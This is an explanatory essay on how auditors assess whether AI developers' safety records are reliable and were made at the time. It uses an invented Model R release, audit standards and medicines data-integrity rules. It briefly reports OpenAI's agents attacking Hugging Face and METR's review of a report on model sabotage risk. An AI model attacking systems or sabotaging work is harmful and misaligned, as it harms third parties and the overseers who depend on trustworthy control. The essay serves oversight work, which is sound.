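# AI safety records as audit evidence: how auditors judge whether they are reliable and were made at the time

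## Audits of AI developers and the records they rely on

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) developer examines how the company manages the risks of its models. The auditors have had no part in the work they examine. Some come from outside firms or non-profit organisations. Others belong to the company's internal audit department, which reports to the board and is therefore separate from the teams that build and release models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines outside audits of frontier developers, those that build the most capable models, as third-party verification of their safety and security claims, combined with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. These standards include regulations, industry best practice and the developer's own policies.

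An audit of a safety policy has two parts. Suppose a company has a rule that nobody may release a model until a safety review has taken place and a named manager has approved the release. The auditor has to find out whether the company has written the rule down, whom it binds, and who may grant an exception. The auditor can learn most of this from current documents, and staff can demonstrate the rest. The auditor also has to find out whether the company followed the rule over some past period, for instance at every release in the previous year. Accountants make the same distinction between the design of a control and its operation, since a company can have an excellent rule and ignore it whenever a launch date is close.

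Checking past compliance is harder because the review, in which several people read test results and reached a decision, is over by the time the auditor arrives. If the company has kept the version of the model that it released, rerunning the tests six months later can show how that model behaves, and may even reproduce the original scores, but it cannot show that anybody weighed those scores before the release. The auditor can question the people who were there, if they still work at the company and remember. Beyond that, the auditor depends on records. Auditors call the information they use to reach a conclusion *audit evidence*. Its *reliability* is how far they can trust it, given its source and how it was made and kept.

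Until recently, outside checks on AI developers mostly did not address such questions. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found that external assurance concentrated on particular model capabilities and security certification, with little evidence that it covered company governance or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks. Much has changed in the year since, at least in laws and company commitments.

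### Who asks for audits

Illinois is the only US state that requires independent audits of AI developers. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had laws on frontier developers, but neither requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Californian approach as one in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies gain the power to check.

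The Illinois audit is annual and starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company qualifies when it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had combined revenue with its affiliates above $500 million in the preceding year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. An auditor therefore has to check that the framework exists and that the company followed it when deploying a model.

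The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and describe the information the auditor used. The company must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but it may forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read on its premises. This could matter for old records, because an auditor who cannot keep a copy of a memo cannot compare it with a version that turns up a year later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the penalty for failing to have the audit done at up to $1 million for an initial violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

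The federal arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Each company commits to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the findings of both. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method, so audits may differ considerably between companies. On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI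 accord on Thursday*, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company for a time. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models. They could sit in on a release review, but for releases that predate their arrival they have to rely on records, as any other auditor would. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving such access to a team from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but cannot see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information.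 A release review could be withheld from them as privileged if the company's lawyers wrote it as legal advice.

OpenAI's version is narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, the company named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. They may see model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation as their task requires, and may talk to staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed to in September, and that OpenAI selects the employees with whom Apollo may speak. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, Apollo may not publish information from those conversations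 unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Such an attestation is close to what auditors call a *written representation*, a company's formal statement to its auditor that something is true. If the company declines to give one, the assessor needs other evidence, which for a past event usually means a record.

The remaining demand comes from internal audit departments. Gomez and colleagues suggest that such a department could examine release gates (points a model may not pass without approval), safety committees, and senior staff's powers to override either. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management, but lets them decide who does the checking.

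### The records

Gomez and colleagues sort the information an internal auditor might want into four groups. Structural information, such as governance frameworks, safety policies and organisation charts, mainly helps establish whether a rule exists. To judge whether staff followed it, the auditor turns to procedural information such as internal reports, operational information such as staff interviews and test outputs, and technical information such as evaluations and system logs. Six kinds of record are likely to matter most at a developer that reviews its models before release. The table gives the usual arrangement, though practice varies between companies.

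| Record | Who makes it | When | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation log | Testing software, mostly automatically | While a test runs | The researchers who ran the test |
| Review memo | The safety reviewer or review team | After the tests, before the release decision | Whoever decides on the release |
| Ticket | Staff, in task-tracking software that adds the times | From the start of a task until its close | The team doing the work |
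| Sign-off email | The manager with authority to approve | On approval | The release team |
| System card | The developer's research and policy staff | At or around release | The public, customers and regulators |
| Risk report | The developer's risk staff | Periodically | The public and outside reviewers |

An evaluation log shows that a test ran and what the model scored, but not that a person read the result. A review memo should record which results the reviewer considered, what worried them, and why they thought release was acceptable or not. A *sign-off* is a named person's recorded approval for a step to go ahead. It can be a single line, so it may confirm a decision without showing what the approver had read. A ticket helps establish the order of events, because tracking software normally records who moved a task from "in review" to "approved" and when.

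System cards and risk reports are written for outsiders. A *system card* is a document that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Under the Illinois Act, it can also contain the transparency report that a developer must publish when it deploys a model. A *risk report* is a developer's periodic published assessment of the risks its models pose, and it may cover several models at once. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times over the past year, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Both kinds of document summarise work that others recorded elsewhere, so an auditor who wants to know whether a particular meeting took place will generally have to go back to the memo, ticket or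 email.

Auditors can have more of this material than they can read. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and a third researcher investigated at OpenAI, spending six days on site in all. According to Mother Jones, they acknowledged that there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement was significantly worse than that of human researchers. A single release review leaves a far smaller file, and an auditor can read all of it. The difficulty in that case is establishing where the file came from and when it was made.

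### The release of Model R

An invented case shows the difficulty. A developer has a policy under which every model must go through a safety review and receive a sign-off before release. It releases a model, Model R, on 12 March 2026 at 17:00 UTC (Coordinated Universal Time). On 1 September 2026 it learns that there will be an audit. None of the three state laws requires an independent audit at that date, so the audit is presumably one to which the company has agreed. The auditor asks for the release file and receives four items:

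- an evaluation log entry for 9 March;
- a review memo dated 10 March;
- a sign-off email dated 11 March;
- the system card, which the company published on 12 March.

The auditor can quickly confirm that the policy exists, but also needs to know whether the review took place before the release. The file lists the test, review, approval and publication in the order the policy requires, which suggests that it did. But the audit was announced 173 days after the release, and the auditor has the file as it stood in September. The writer or a word processor supplied the date at the top of a memo, so that date does not prove when the memo was written.

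The memo is especially important because it is the only direct record of the review. The log entry, if genuine, shows that a test was run on 9 March, but not whether anyone reviewed the result. The email shows an approval on 11 March, but a manager can approve a release without a review. The system card was public on the day of release and may well mention a review, but any such mention would be the company's own account of its conduct.

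The memo could have been produced in several ways. The reviewer may have written it on 10 March, on finishing the review. That would make it a *contemporaneous record*, meaning one made during an event or very soon after, by someone or something with direct knowledge of it. Software can also make such a record, as when a testing system writes its log during a test. A contemporaneous record may still be mistaken or dishonest. Its advantage is that the writer did not yet know how the release would turn out, or that an auditor would want to see the memo.

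Alternatively, the reviewer may have written it in September from memory, calendar entries and the evaluation log. It is then a *reconstructed record*, one written later from memory or other material. Such a record can be accurate, and it is sometimes the best account still available. But by September the reviewer has had six months to forget details, and knows what the policy required and what answer would suit the company.

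If the reviewer wrote the memo in September and dated it 10 March, the memo is *backdated*, meaning that its date is earlier than the day it was written. A backdated memo has no value as evidence of timing, and it gives the auditor a reason to look harder at the sign-off email and everything else the same people supplied. The review may still have happened. For example, the reviewer could have done the work properly in March and written it up only when the auditor asked for the record.

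The reviewer in the last example could honestly have filed a *late entry*, a record added afterwards that states who added it, when and why. In a memo dated 3 September, the reviewer might explain that they reviewed Model R on 10 March, wrote nothing down at the time, and are doing so now because of the audit. The account of the review could match the backdated version word for word, but the auditor would know it was written nearly six months later and could look for something from March to support it, such as a calendar entry or a message to a colleague.

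The memo in the Model R file is dated 10 March. If it is not marked as added later, it is not a late entry, and the auditor has to decide whether the reviewer wrote it in March or somebody backdated it. The reviewer may also have written a memo on 10 March that someone changed after the release without changing the date. In that case, a review took place in time, but the auditor cannot assume that the memo describes what the reviewer concluded.

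## How auditors rank evidence by reliability

The auditor of Model R has four documents, all from the company, and must decide how much each one proves. Financial auditors face the same problem with invoices, contracts and minutes, and their professional standards rank evidence by reliability. Those standards apply to company accounts and do not bind an auditor of an AI developer's safety practices. But the ranking depends on who made the evidence, how they made it and who could have altered it since, and an auditor can ask the same questions about a safety memo.

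### The ranking and its reasons

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies, and its *AS 1105* covers evidence. Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing, whose ISA 500 covers evidence. New Zealand's edition, the External Reporting Board's *ISA (NZ) 500* (2011), reproduces the international text with some local changes. AS 1105 and ISA 500 both separate the quantity of evidence from its quality, and divide quality into reliability and *relevance*, which is how much the evidence bears on the question. For example, an evaluation log can be highly reliable but have little relevance to whether anybody reviewed the results.

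Auditors generally rank evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company above evidence from inside it, because the outsider, unlike the company, usually has no stake in the answer. One exception ISA 500 gives is an independent source that lacks knowledge. This exception matters at an AI developer, since few outsiders know what happened in an internal meeting.

A company's own records rank higher when it has effective controls over them, such as limits on who can edit a file and an automatic history of changes. If every employee can rewrite a memo without leaving a trace, the auditor depends on the honesty of all of them. Forgery is harder when only two administrators can edit the memo and the system records each change, because a forger needs their help or has to bypass the controls.

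Auditors also prefer evidence they obtain themselves, because anyone who passes it on may misremember it, leave parts out or change it. Watching staff carry out a procedure therefore ranks above asking about it. But AS 1105 notes that observation covers only the time when the auditor is watching, and that people may behave differently when watched. Both limits apply to the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, who would see only how each company conducts a review with an outsider in the room.

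Originals rank above copies because copying can lose or change information. A scan of a signed page can hide an erasure, and a memo exported to PDF keeps the text but not the editing history. How far an auditor can trust a copy depends on the controls over how it was made and stored.

ISA 500 also ranks documents above oral evidence. In its example, which is close to the Model R case, a written record made at the time of a meeting is more reliable than a later oral account of the discussion. A speaker may forget details or adjust the account to suit the listener, while a document's wording stays the same unless somebody alters it.

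Asking staff is nevertheless part of every audit, and their answers can reveal records that the auditor would otherwise have missed. But under AS 1105, inquiry by itself cannot support a conclusion that a control is effective. The person who answers is often the one who operated the control or was responsible for it, and may gain from saying that it worked. A release review is a control, so if the reviewer tells the auditor, "Yes, I reviewed Model R on 10 March", the auditor still needs other evidence.

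ISA 500 describes these rules as generalisations with important exceptions. Neither ISA 500 nor AS 1105 expects the auditor to detect every forgery, and AS 1105 does not require expertise in authenticating documents. If there are signs that a document may be false or that somebody has changed it without telling the auditor, or if two pieces of evidence conflict, the auditor must adapt the planned work and consider the effect on the rest of the audit. ISA 500 also counts some missing information as evidence, for instance when managers refuse to make a statement that the auditor has requested.

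Internal auditors work under separate rules that cover more than accounts. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) requires them to gather information relevant to their work and to base any overall conclusion about a company on "relevant, reliable, and sufficient information". Suggested methods include interviews, watching a process, and examining documents from their owners or from outside sources. According to the guidance, interviews and walk-throughs mostly reveal current conditions. If managers restrict access to people or data and will not relent, the head of internal audit must take the matter to the board.

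The international ranking may soon change in its details. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes ISA 500, published a draft revision in October 2022 (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised) Audit Evidence*, 2022). On 5 August 2026 it published a new draft, which revises the definition of audit evidence to reflect the digital environment and strengthens the requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability (IAASB, 2026). The consultation closes on 15 December 2026 (IAASB, *Latest On Our Projects*, 2026), and the IAASB aims to have a final text in the last quarter of 2027 (IAASB, *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026).

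### Outside evidence that passes through the company

A document from an independent source can still reach the auditor through the company being audited. Suppose a developer hires a laboratory to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The laboratory sends the developer its results as a PDF, and the developer forwards the file to its auditor. Even if the laboratory is independent and expert, the developer could have removed a page from the PDF before sending it on.

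Until recently, US standards did not specify what an auditor should do in this situation. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) added paragraph .10A to AS 1105, which covers information that a company receives from outside and gives the auditor in electronic form. It applies to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The auditor must first understand where the information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it, including any changes the company made. The auditor must then either test whether the company modified the information and evaluate the effect of any changes, or test the company's controls over the information.

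The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents the US audit profession, objected that the proposal appeared to require tests of information technology controls whenever the auditor chose to rely on controls. It wanted the auditor's assessment of risk to determine how much testing was necessary. The dispute is partly about cost. A large company receives many electronic invoices, most of them small, and few people would have a reason to falsify any particular one. But electronic documents are easy to edit, and the changes may not be visible on the page.

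The board kept the paragraph but relaxed its enforcement. Under the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence*, published on 18 September 2025, an auditor may not need separate testing, depending on the risk, the importance of the information and the results of other work. If the auditor concludes from these factors that there is no more than a remote possibility of a modification that would make the information unreliable, the board will not treat the lack of separate testing as a violation. This largely meets the Center's objection, but it relies heavily on the auditor's judgement of how likely such a modification is.

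The PCAOB staff's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025), written the following month, describes cases where the auditor does and does not need a separate test of reliability. The auditor does not need one for small invoices from many unrelated vendors, which the company stores exactly as they arrive. The auditor does have to test customer payments that arrive through an automated bank feed, because the company's software converts the data. One way is to compare a selection of payments with bank statements already found reliable. In a third case, the company supplies a file of tax rates, and the auditor compares it with the rates on the tax authorities' websites. That comparison is already part of the audit, and it also establishes whether the file is reliable.

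Unlike the small invoices, the laboratory's report on the AI model is a single document that the release decision may have depended on, and the developer would benefit if an unwelcome result disappeared. The auditor's simplest course is to ask the laboratory for its own copy, as the auditor in the staff's example went to the tax authorities. The company made the four records in the Model R file itself, and for such records AS 1105 requires the auditor to test whether the information is accurate and complete, or to test the controls meant to keep it so.

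### How far AI audits rely on the company's word

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) to show readers of an audit report how much of the whole audit rested on the company's own statements, which a ranking of individual documents does not show. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company.

They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. These auditors can catch a false claim that conflicts with their own tests or with another document in the file, but they would probably miss a set of false documents that agree with one another.

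AAL-2, proposed as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, involves more access to non-public information, less reliance on company statements and an assessment of risk across the company. For Model R, auditors could read the reviewer's other messages from March as well as the four documents the company chose to supply. A forger would then have to make the false memo consistent with many more records, including some the forger may not know about. Deception would be harder, though still possible for a company that controls all of the material.

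Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally achievable. They claim that auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company only at AAL-4. At AAL-3, an auditor would take less for granted than at AAL-2 but still could not rule out a determined effort to mislead. Since the Model R audit can reach AAL-2 at most, its auditor can report that the evidence supports the company's account, but should add that this conclusion assumes the company did not set out to deceive.

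### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report

The most detailed public example of an outsider working with company-supplied evidence is probably METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by the models that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR assessed whether the information was adequate and the reasoning rigorous, and said whether it agreed with the conclusions.

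Anthropic gave METR non-public evidence in three forms: existing internal materials, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. The existing materials included:

- the unredacted risk report;
- a draft review of that report by an internal team that stress-tests the company's alignment work;
- sample data from tests that Anthropic had run for the Claude 4 system card;
- the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 did not cross a threshold for autonomy in its safety policy.

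The auditors' ranking would generally place these materials above the written answers, and the written answers above the interviews. All three came from the company, however, and the existing materials were of different kinds. Anthropic had produced the test data and the threshold evidence for earlier decisions, before METR's questions could influence them. The risk report was itself the argument under review. The internal team's draft could still be valuable if it criticised the report, since a company gains little from inventing criticism of itself.

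Near the start METR also asked Anthropic to complete an *assurance checklist*, confirming assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. The checklist resembled one that METR had used in evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5. METR published the checklist but was unable to publish Anthropic's answers. With a checklist, the company confirms in writing assumptions that a reviewer might otherwise make without stating them. If one of these statements is false, the company has misinformed the reviewer on a specific point and cannot claim that it was never asked. But a written answer is still a response to an inquiry, so under the accountants' rules it would not be enough on its own.

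METR followed up on some of the answers and on statements in the unredacted materials. For example, it asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring systems and how it had calculated the increase in effective computing power between models. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the work behind it. A "yes" to that question would be strong evidence, because the company would be disclosing something against its interest, but a "no" is much weaker, since the employees who answer may not know about a complaint that a colleague made elsewhere.

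METR agreed that the risk was very low. For Opus 4, it could draw partly on measurements it had made before the review of how long a task the model could complete, which did not depend on Anthropic's account. Its agreement about Opus 4.1 rested on information that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. METR also influenced the report. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final one listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. None of METR's three criteria tested when Anthropic had made a document. That was reasonable for a review of an argument about risk, but the auditor of Model R is asking about a past event, so dates are essential.

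### The ranking in numbers

AS 1105 and ISA 500 attach no numbers to their rankings, but a little probability shows why the rules usually work and when they fail. All the figures here are invented. Suppose that before opening the release file, the auditor thinks it 70% likely that the review of Model R took place, judging by the policy and by the company's conduct at other releases. In odds, that is 7 to 3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the odds after the auditor has seen a record:

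odds after = odds before × (chance of the record if there was a review ÷ chance of the record if there was none)

Suppose the memo would be in the file 95% of the time if the review happened, and 60% of the time if it didn't, because staff at this company fill gaps in the file when somebody asks for it. The odds that the review happened are then 7 × 0.95 to 3 × 0.60, or 6.65 to 1.80, which is a probability of about 79%. The memo raises the auditor's estimate by only nine points, from 70%.

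Now suppose the company files its memos in a system that staff cannot alter afterwards, and that a memo would turn up without a review only 2% of the time. The odds that the review happened become 6.65 to 0.06, or about 99%. The memo may be worded identically in both cases, and the odds differ only because the company is now less likely to have the memo without having done the review. Most of the auditors' rules are rough guides to that likelihood. An outside source, strong controls and direct observation all make the evidence less likely to exist if the event did not happen. Inquiry is weak because a reviewer who skipped the review may well claim to have done it.

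A missing memo is informative for the same reason. If the auditor finds none, the probability that a review took place falls from 70% to about 23% at the first company and about 11% at the second. These figures assume that staff at both companies nearly always write a memo when they carry out a review. If a company's reviewers often write nothing down, a missing memo is much weaker evidence that no review took place.

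#### Copies of one source

Suppose the file also contains a slide for the board and a paragraph in a project summary, both stating that the safety review took place on 10 March. If both statements were copied from the memo, they would appear whether or not the memo was true, so they add nothing and the probability stays at 79%. An auditor who treated the memo, the slide and the paragraph as three separate records, each with the 95% and 60% figures, would multiply the odds three times and wrongly reach about 90%.

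Under AS 1105, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. This rule is sound for company files because records inside one company are seldom independent. The same few people often write them, from the same notes and with the same interest in the outcome. The rule is too strict as a general claim about probability, since ten weak but truly independent records, each with the same figures, would raise the auditor's confidence above 99%. The auditor should therefore find out where each author got the information before counting documents.

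#### A frank email and a formal letter

The preference for outside sources can also mislead. Suppose the auditor finds an email that the reviewer sent to a friend on another team on the evening of 10 March, complaining that the review had taken all day and that one of the biology results still bothered her. The auditor also receives a formal letter from an outside consultancy stating that the developer conducts a safety review before every release. The letter ranks higher if the auditor considers only the source.

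Most reviewers would never send such an email, so it might exist only 20% of the time after a review. Hardly anybody would send it without a review, perhaps 0.5% of the time. The letter is likely in either case, perhaps 90% with a review and 70% without, because the consultants relied on what managers told them about the usual procedure.

| Record | Chance if there was a review | Chance if there was none | Probability of a review, starting from 70% |
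|---|---|---|---|
| Memo in a folder that staff can edit | 95% | 60% | 79% |
| Memo in a system that staff cannot alter | 95% | 2% | 99% |
| Frank internal email | 20% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Formal letter from a consultancy | 90% | 70% | 75% |

The email is stronger because its author had direct knowledge of this particular review, was not writing for an auditor, and mentioned a doubt that someone inventing a review would have little reason to include. The consultants were independent of the review but knew nothing about it, and their letter was less relevant because it concerned the company's general practice. The ranking allows an auditor to prefer the email if the auditor applies the condition about knowledge and considers relevance alongside reliability. In *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* (2021), PCAOB staff warned that the more relevant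 information may not be the most reliable, and vice versa, according to CFO Dive's *How well is the opinion of your company's performance supported*.

The 0.5% figure is based on the assumption that the email dates from March. If the reviewer could have inserted it into the mail system in September, the auditor would have to raise that figure a good deal, and the email might be no more useful than the memo.

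### Ranking the Model R records

The auditor is checking whether a safety review took place before 17:00 UTC on 12 March. This ranking of the evidence is provisional because the auditor knows nothing yet about the company's controls.

| Reliability | Record | Why it ranks there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluation log entry, 9 March | Software made it during the test, and the auditor may be able to rerun the test on the saved model |
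| 2 | Sign-off email, 11 March | The sender, the recipients and the mail server may each hold a copy |
| 3 | System card, 12 March | Outsiders could read it from that day, but it is the company's account of itself |
| 4 | Review memo, 10 March | One file from the company, with a date that the author may have typed |

Ranking the four pieces of evidence by reliability almost reverses their ranking by relevance. The log is probably the hardest to fake, but it is the least relevant to the question. The memo is the only direct record of the review and would settle the question if the auditor could trust it, but it currently has the weakest support.

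The system card is hard to rank. The company cannot easily change what outsiders downloaded in March, so the card's date is the most secure of the four, and an auditor interested only in the date would put it first. Any statement in the card about a review also cannot be a response to the audit, which the company learned of in September. But the company had other reasons in March to claim it had done a review, since its own policy required one.

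Agreement between the four records would help less than it seems to. Suppose the memo and the sign-off email mention the same doubt about the biology results. If the reviewer wrote the memo in March and the manager read it before approving the release, the auditor should expect this match. But somebody writing the memo in September could have copied the doubt from the email. The match is useful only if the memo contains something that the later writer could not have found in the other records and that the auditor can check elsewhere.

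The auditor can get more reliable evidence by changing how they obtain it. They can watch an administrator retrieve the sign-off email from the mail server instead of accepting a forwarded copy. They can interview the reviewer and the manager separately and ask each what worried them about the model. If an outside laboratory tested Model R, it can confirm when it sent its results and to whom. It may also hold a copy of the memo, if the reviewer shared it at the time. That copy would be better evidence than the company's original, because the company has had no chance to change it since.

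## What counts as a record made at the time

The memo in the Model R file ranked last largely because the auditor cannot tell when the reviewer wrote it. No general rule sets how soon after an event someone must make a record for it to count as contemporaneous. Drug inspectors, courts and the regulator of auditors have each had to decide this for the records they depend on, and their answers differ.

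### From automatic capture to backdating

The scale below combines rules from several fields and ranks records by how well they show that an event happened when the company says it did. No single standard contains the whole scale.

| Kind of record | Example for Model R | Value as evidence of timing |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic capture | Testing software writes a log entry while the test runs on 9 March | Strongest, since nobody has to remember to write it and a clock supplies the time |
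| Same-day note | The reviewer writes the memo on 10 March, on finishing the review | Strong, if the auditor can confirm the date |
| Note within a set deadline | Company policy allows 14 days, and the reviewer writes the memo on 20 March | Fair, but by then the model is public |
| Openly late entry | A memo dated 3 September that explains why it is late | Weak alone, but it tells the auditor what to check |
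| Unmarked reconstruction | An undated memo, written in September, that reads as if it came from March | Weaker, since a reader may take it for a March record |
| Backdated record | A memo written in September and dated 10 March | None, and it casts doubt on the rest of the file |

The scale concerns timing and openness about timing. Even an automatic log can be wrong if somebody set up the test badly.

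Elapsed time is only a rough guide to how a record should be classified, because the writer may learn things before writing it. Suppose users found a dangerous flaw in Model R on the evening of 12 March. A memo written the next morning would describe a review only three days old, but the reviewer would already know which test result mattered and might give it more space than it had received in the review. A memo written on 11 March could not be influenced by that knowledge. A developer therefore gains more from requiring the memo before the release than from setting a short deadline after it.

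An entry marked as late ranks above an unmarked reconstruction, even one with the same wording, because the reader can tell it was written later. Backdated entries rank last because the writer has misled the reader about the date, as some companies did with stock options. A date that looks wrong can also be an honest mistake. If a form has only one date field, a reviewer may enter the date of the review instead of the date of writing, so forms should have a field for each.

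### How people fill in records afterwards

Doctors often ask patients to recall the pain or fatigue of recent weeks. Stone, Shiffman and colleagues (2002), in *Patient non-compliance with paper diaries*, noted that such recall is unreliable, so researchers give patients diaries to fill in close to the time. This works only if patients fill them in on time, and a researcher who collects paper diaries at the end of a study cannot tell from them whether patients did.

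*Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* (2003) measured how far reported entry times can differ from actual ones. Patients with chronic pain had to make three diary entries a day at set times for 21 days. Some used a paper diary with hidden sensors that recorded when they used it, and others used an electronic diary that time-stamped each entry. The paper group handed in cards reporting that they had made 90% of the required entries within 15 minutes of the set times, but the sensors showed that they had made only 11% on time. On 32% of the study days they did not open the diary, yet they reported more than 90% compliance for those days. The electronic group made 94% of the required entries on time.

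Some patients must therefore have written entries for days that had already passed or had not yet come. *Factors That Influence the Use of Electronic Diaries in Health Care*, a review, mentions patients who completed their paper diaries in the car park before seeing the clinician.

The electronic diary had several features to encourage compliance, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the time stamp. Other diary trials have found smaller gaps, and a professional who writes one memo per release has an easier task than a patient in pain who has to make three entries a day. But most of the times the patients wrote down were false, even though they had far less to gain from a false time than a company facing an audit does.

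Late accounts can also be inaccurate because people who know how things turned out misremember what they expected, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate how likely various outcomes of the trips were. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

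If Model R caused no trouble between March and September, a reviewer who was worried in March may sincerely write in September that the results looked reassuring. After an incident, the same reviewer might remember a warning that was never given. A late memo is therefore better evidence of which tests the reviewer read than of how worried the reviewer was. The auditor may also be able to check which tests the reviewer read.

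### The rules for medicines data

Drug inspectors are in much the same position as the auditor of Model R. They often arrive after a factory has tested and released a batch, and have to judge from its records whether staff did the tests properly. In the United States the inspectors work for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) uses the acronym ALCOA for the qualities that data should have. Applied to the review memo, they would mean the following:

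- **Attributable:** the auditor can tell which person wrote the memo, which is impossible if several staff share a login.
- **Legible:** the text is readable and permanent.
- **Contemporaneous:** the reviewer wrote it when doing the review.
- **Original:** it is the first version, or a true copy that keeps the information about who made it and when.
- **Accurate:** it describes correctly what the reviewer did and found.

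Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) uses the same list. Its *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018) also mentions a longer version, ALCOA+, which adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. The guidance treats the two versions' requirements as equivalent.

FDA regulations require staff to document certain work "at the time of performance", and the agency's non-binding guidance explains what this means. Staff may not record results on scraps of paper and throw the scraps away after copying the results into the official notebook. Laboratory software should save data after each step, not at the end of a series. The MHRA also expects companies to remove reasons for writing things up later, by providing synchronised clocks and keeping the official forms where the work takes place. It expects them to control blank forms, for instance by numbering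 the pages, so that nobody can recreate a record unnoticed.

If an operator cannot write during the work, for example because the work has to stay sterile, the MHRA allows a second person to keep the record. That person must write as the work happens and name both people, and the operator may countersign afterwards. A developer could do the same by assigning a minute-taker to a release review, since people rarely take good notes while they are arguing.

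Even a good electronic system may record when an entry was saved rather than when the work was done. The MHRA explains that software adds the user's name, the date and the time to its history of changes only when the user saves the entry. If a reviewer read test results all morning and saved the memo at 17:00, the system would show only the 17:00 save. The MHRA therefore wants short intervals between saves.

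The FDA treats an email that authorises the release of a batch of medicine as an official record, which inspectors may review. By that standard, the Model R sign-off email of 11 March would also be an official record, and the company could not delete it as casual correspondence. The medicines rules fit other parts of a safety review less well. Much of a review is reading and discussion, which produce no instrument reading for software to save, so a record is made at the time only if somebody chooses to write one.

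### New analysis of old data

Late analysis of data captured at the time is different from a late record, and it can be strong evidence. Suppose the testing software saved every answer that Model R gave on 9 March, and in September the company rescores those answers with a better method. The new scores date from September, but they are based on data saved in March. If nobody has altered the answers, the new scores may be a better guide to how the model behaved than the ones the reviewer saw.

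Whether a record counts as made at the time depends on what the software saved. The MHRA defines *raw data* as the first capture of information, and requires that it be enough to reconstruct the work in full. If software first captured the data in a form that users can reanalyse, a paper copy does not count as raw data. By this standard, a company that evaluates an AI model would need to have kept the questions, the model's full answers, the settings and the model version. If it kept only the scores, or a chart of them, nobody could check them later without running the test again.

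An analyst can also repeat an analysis until it gives the result they want. The FDA requires a laboratory that reprocesses its results to follow written procedures and keep every result, including failures. The MHRA requires companies to keep repeated adjustments to the settings visible, so that a reader can see whether someone was aiming for a particular result. If an analyst at the developer tries six definitions of a "dangerous" answer and reports the one that gives the lowest rate, the auditor should get all six rates and ideally the model's saved answers.

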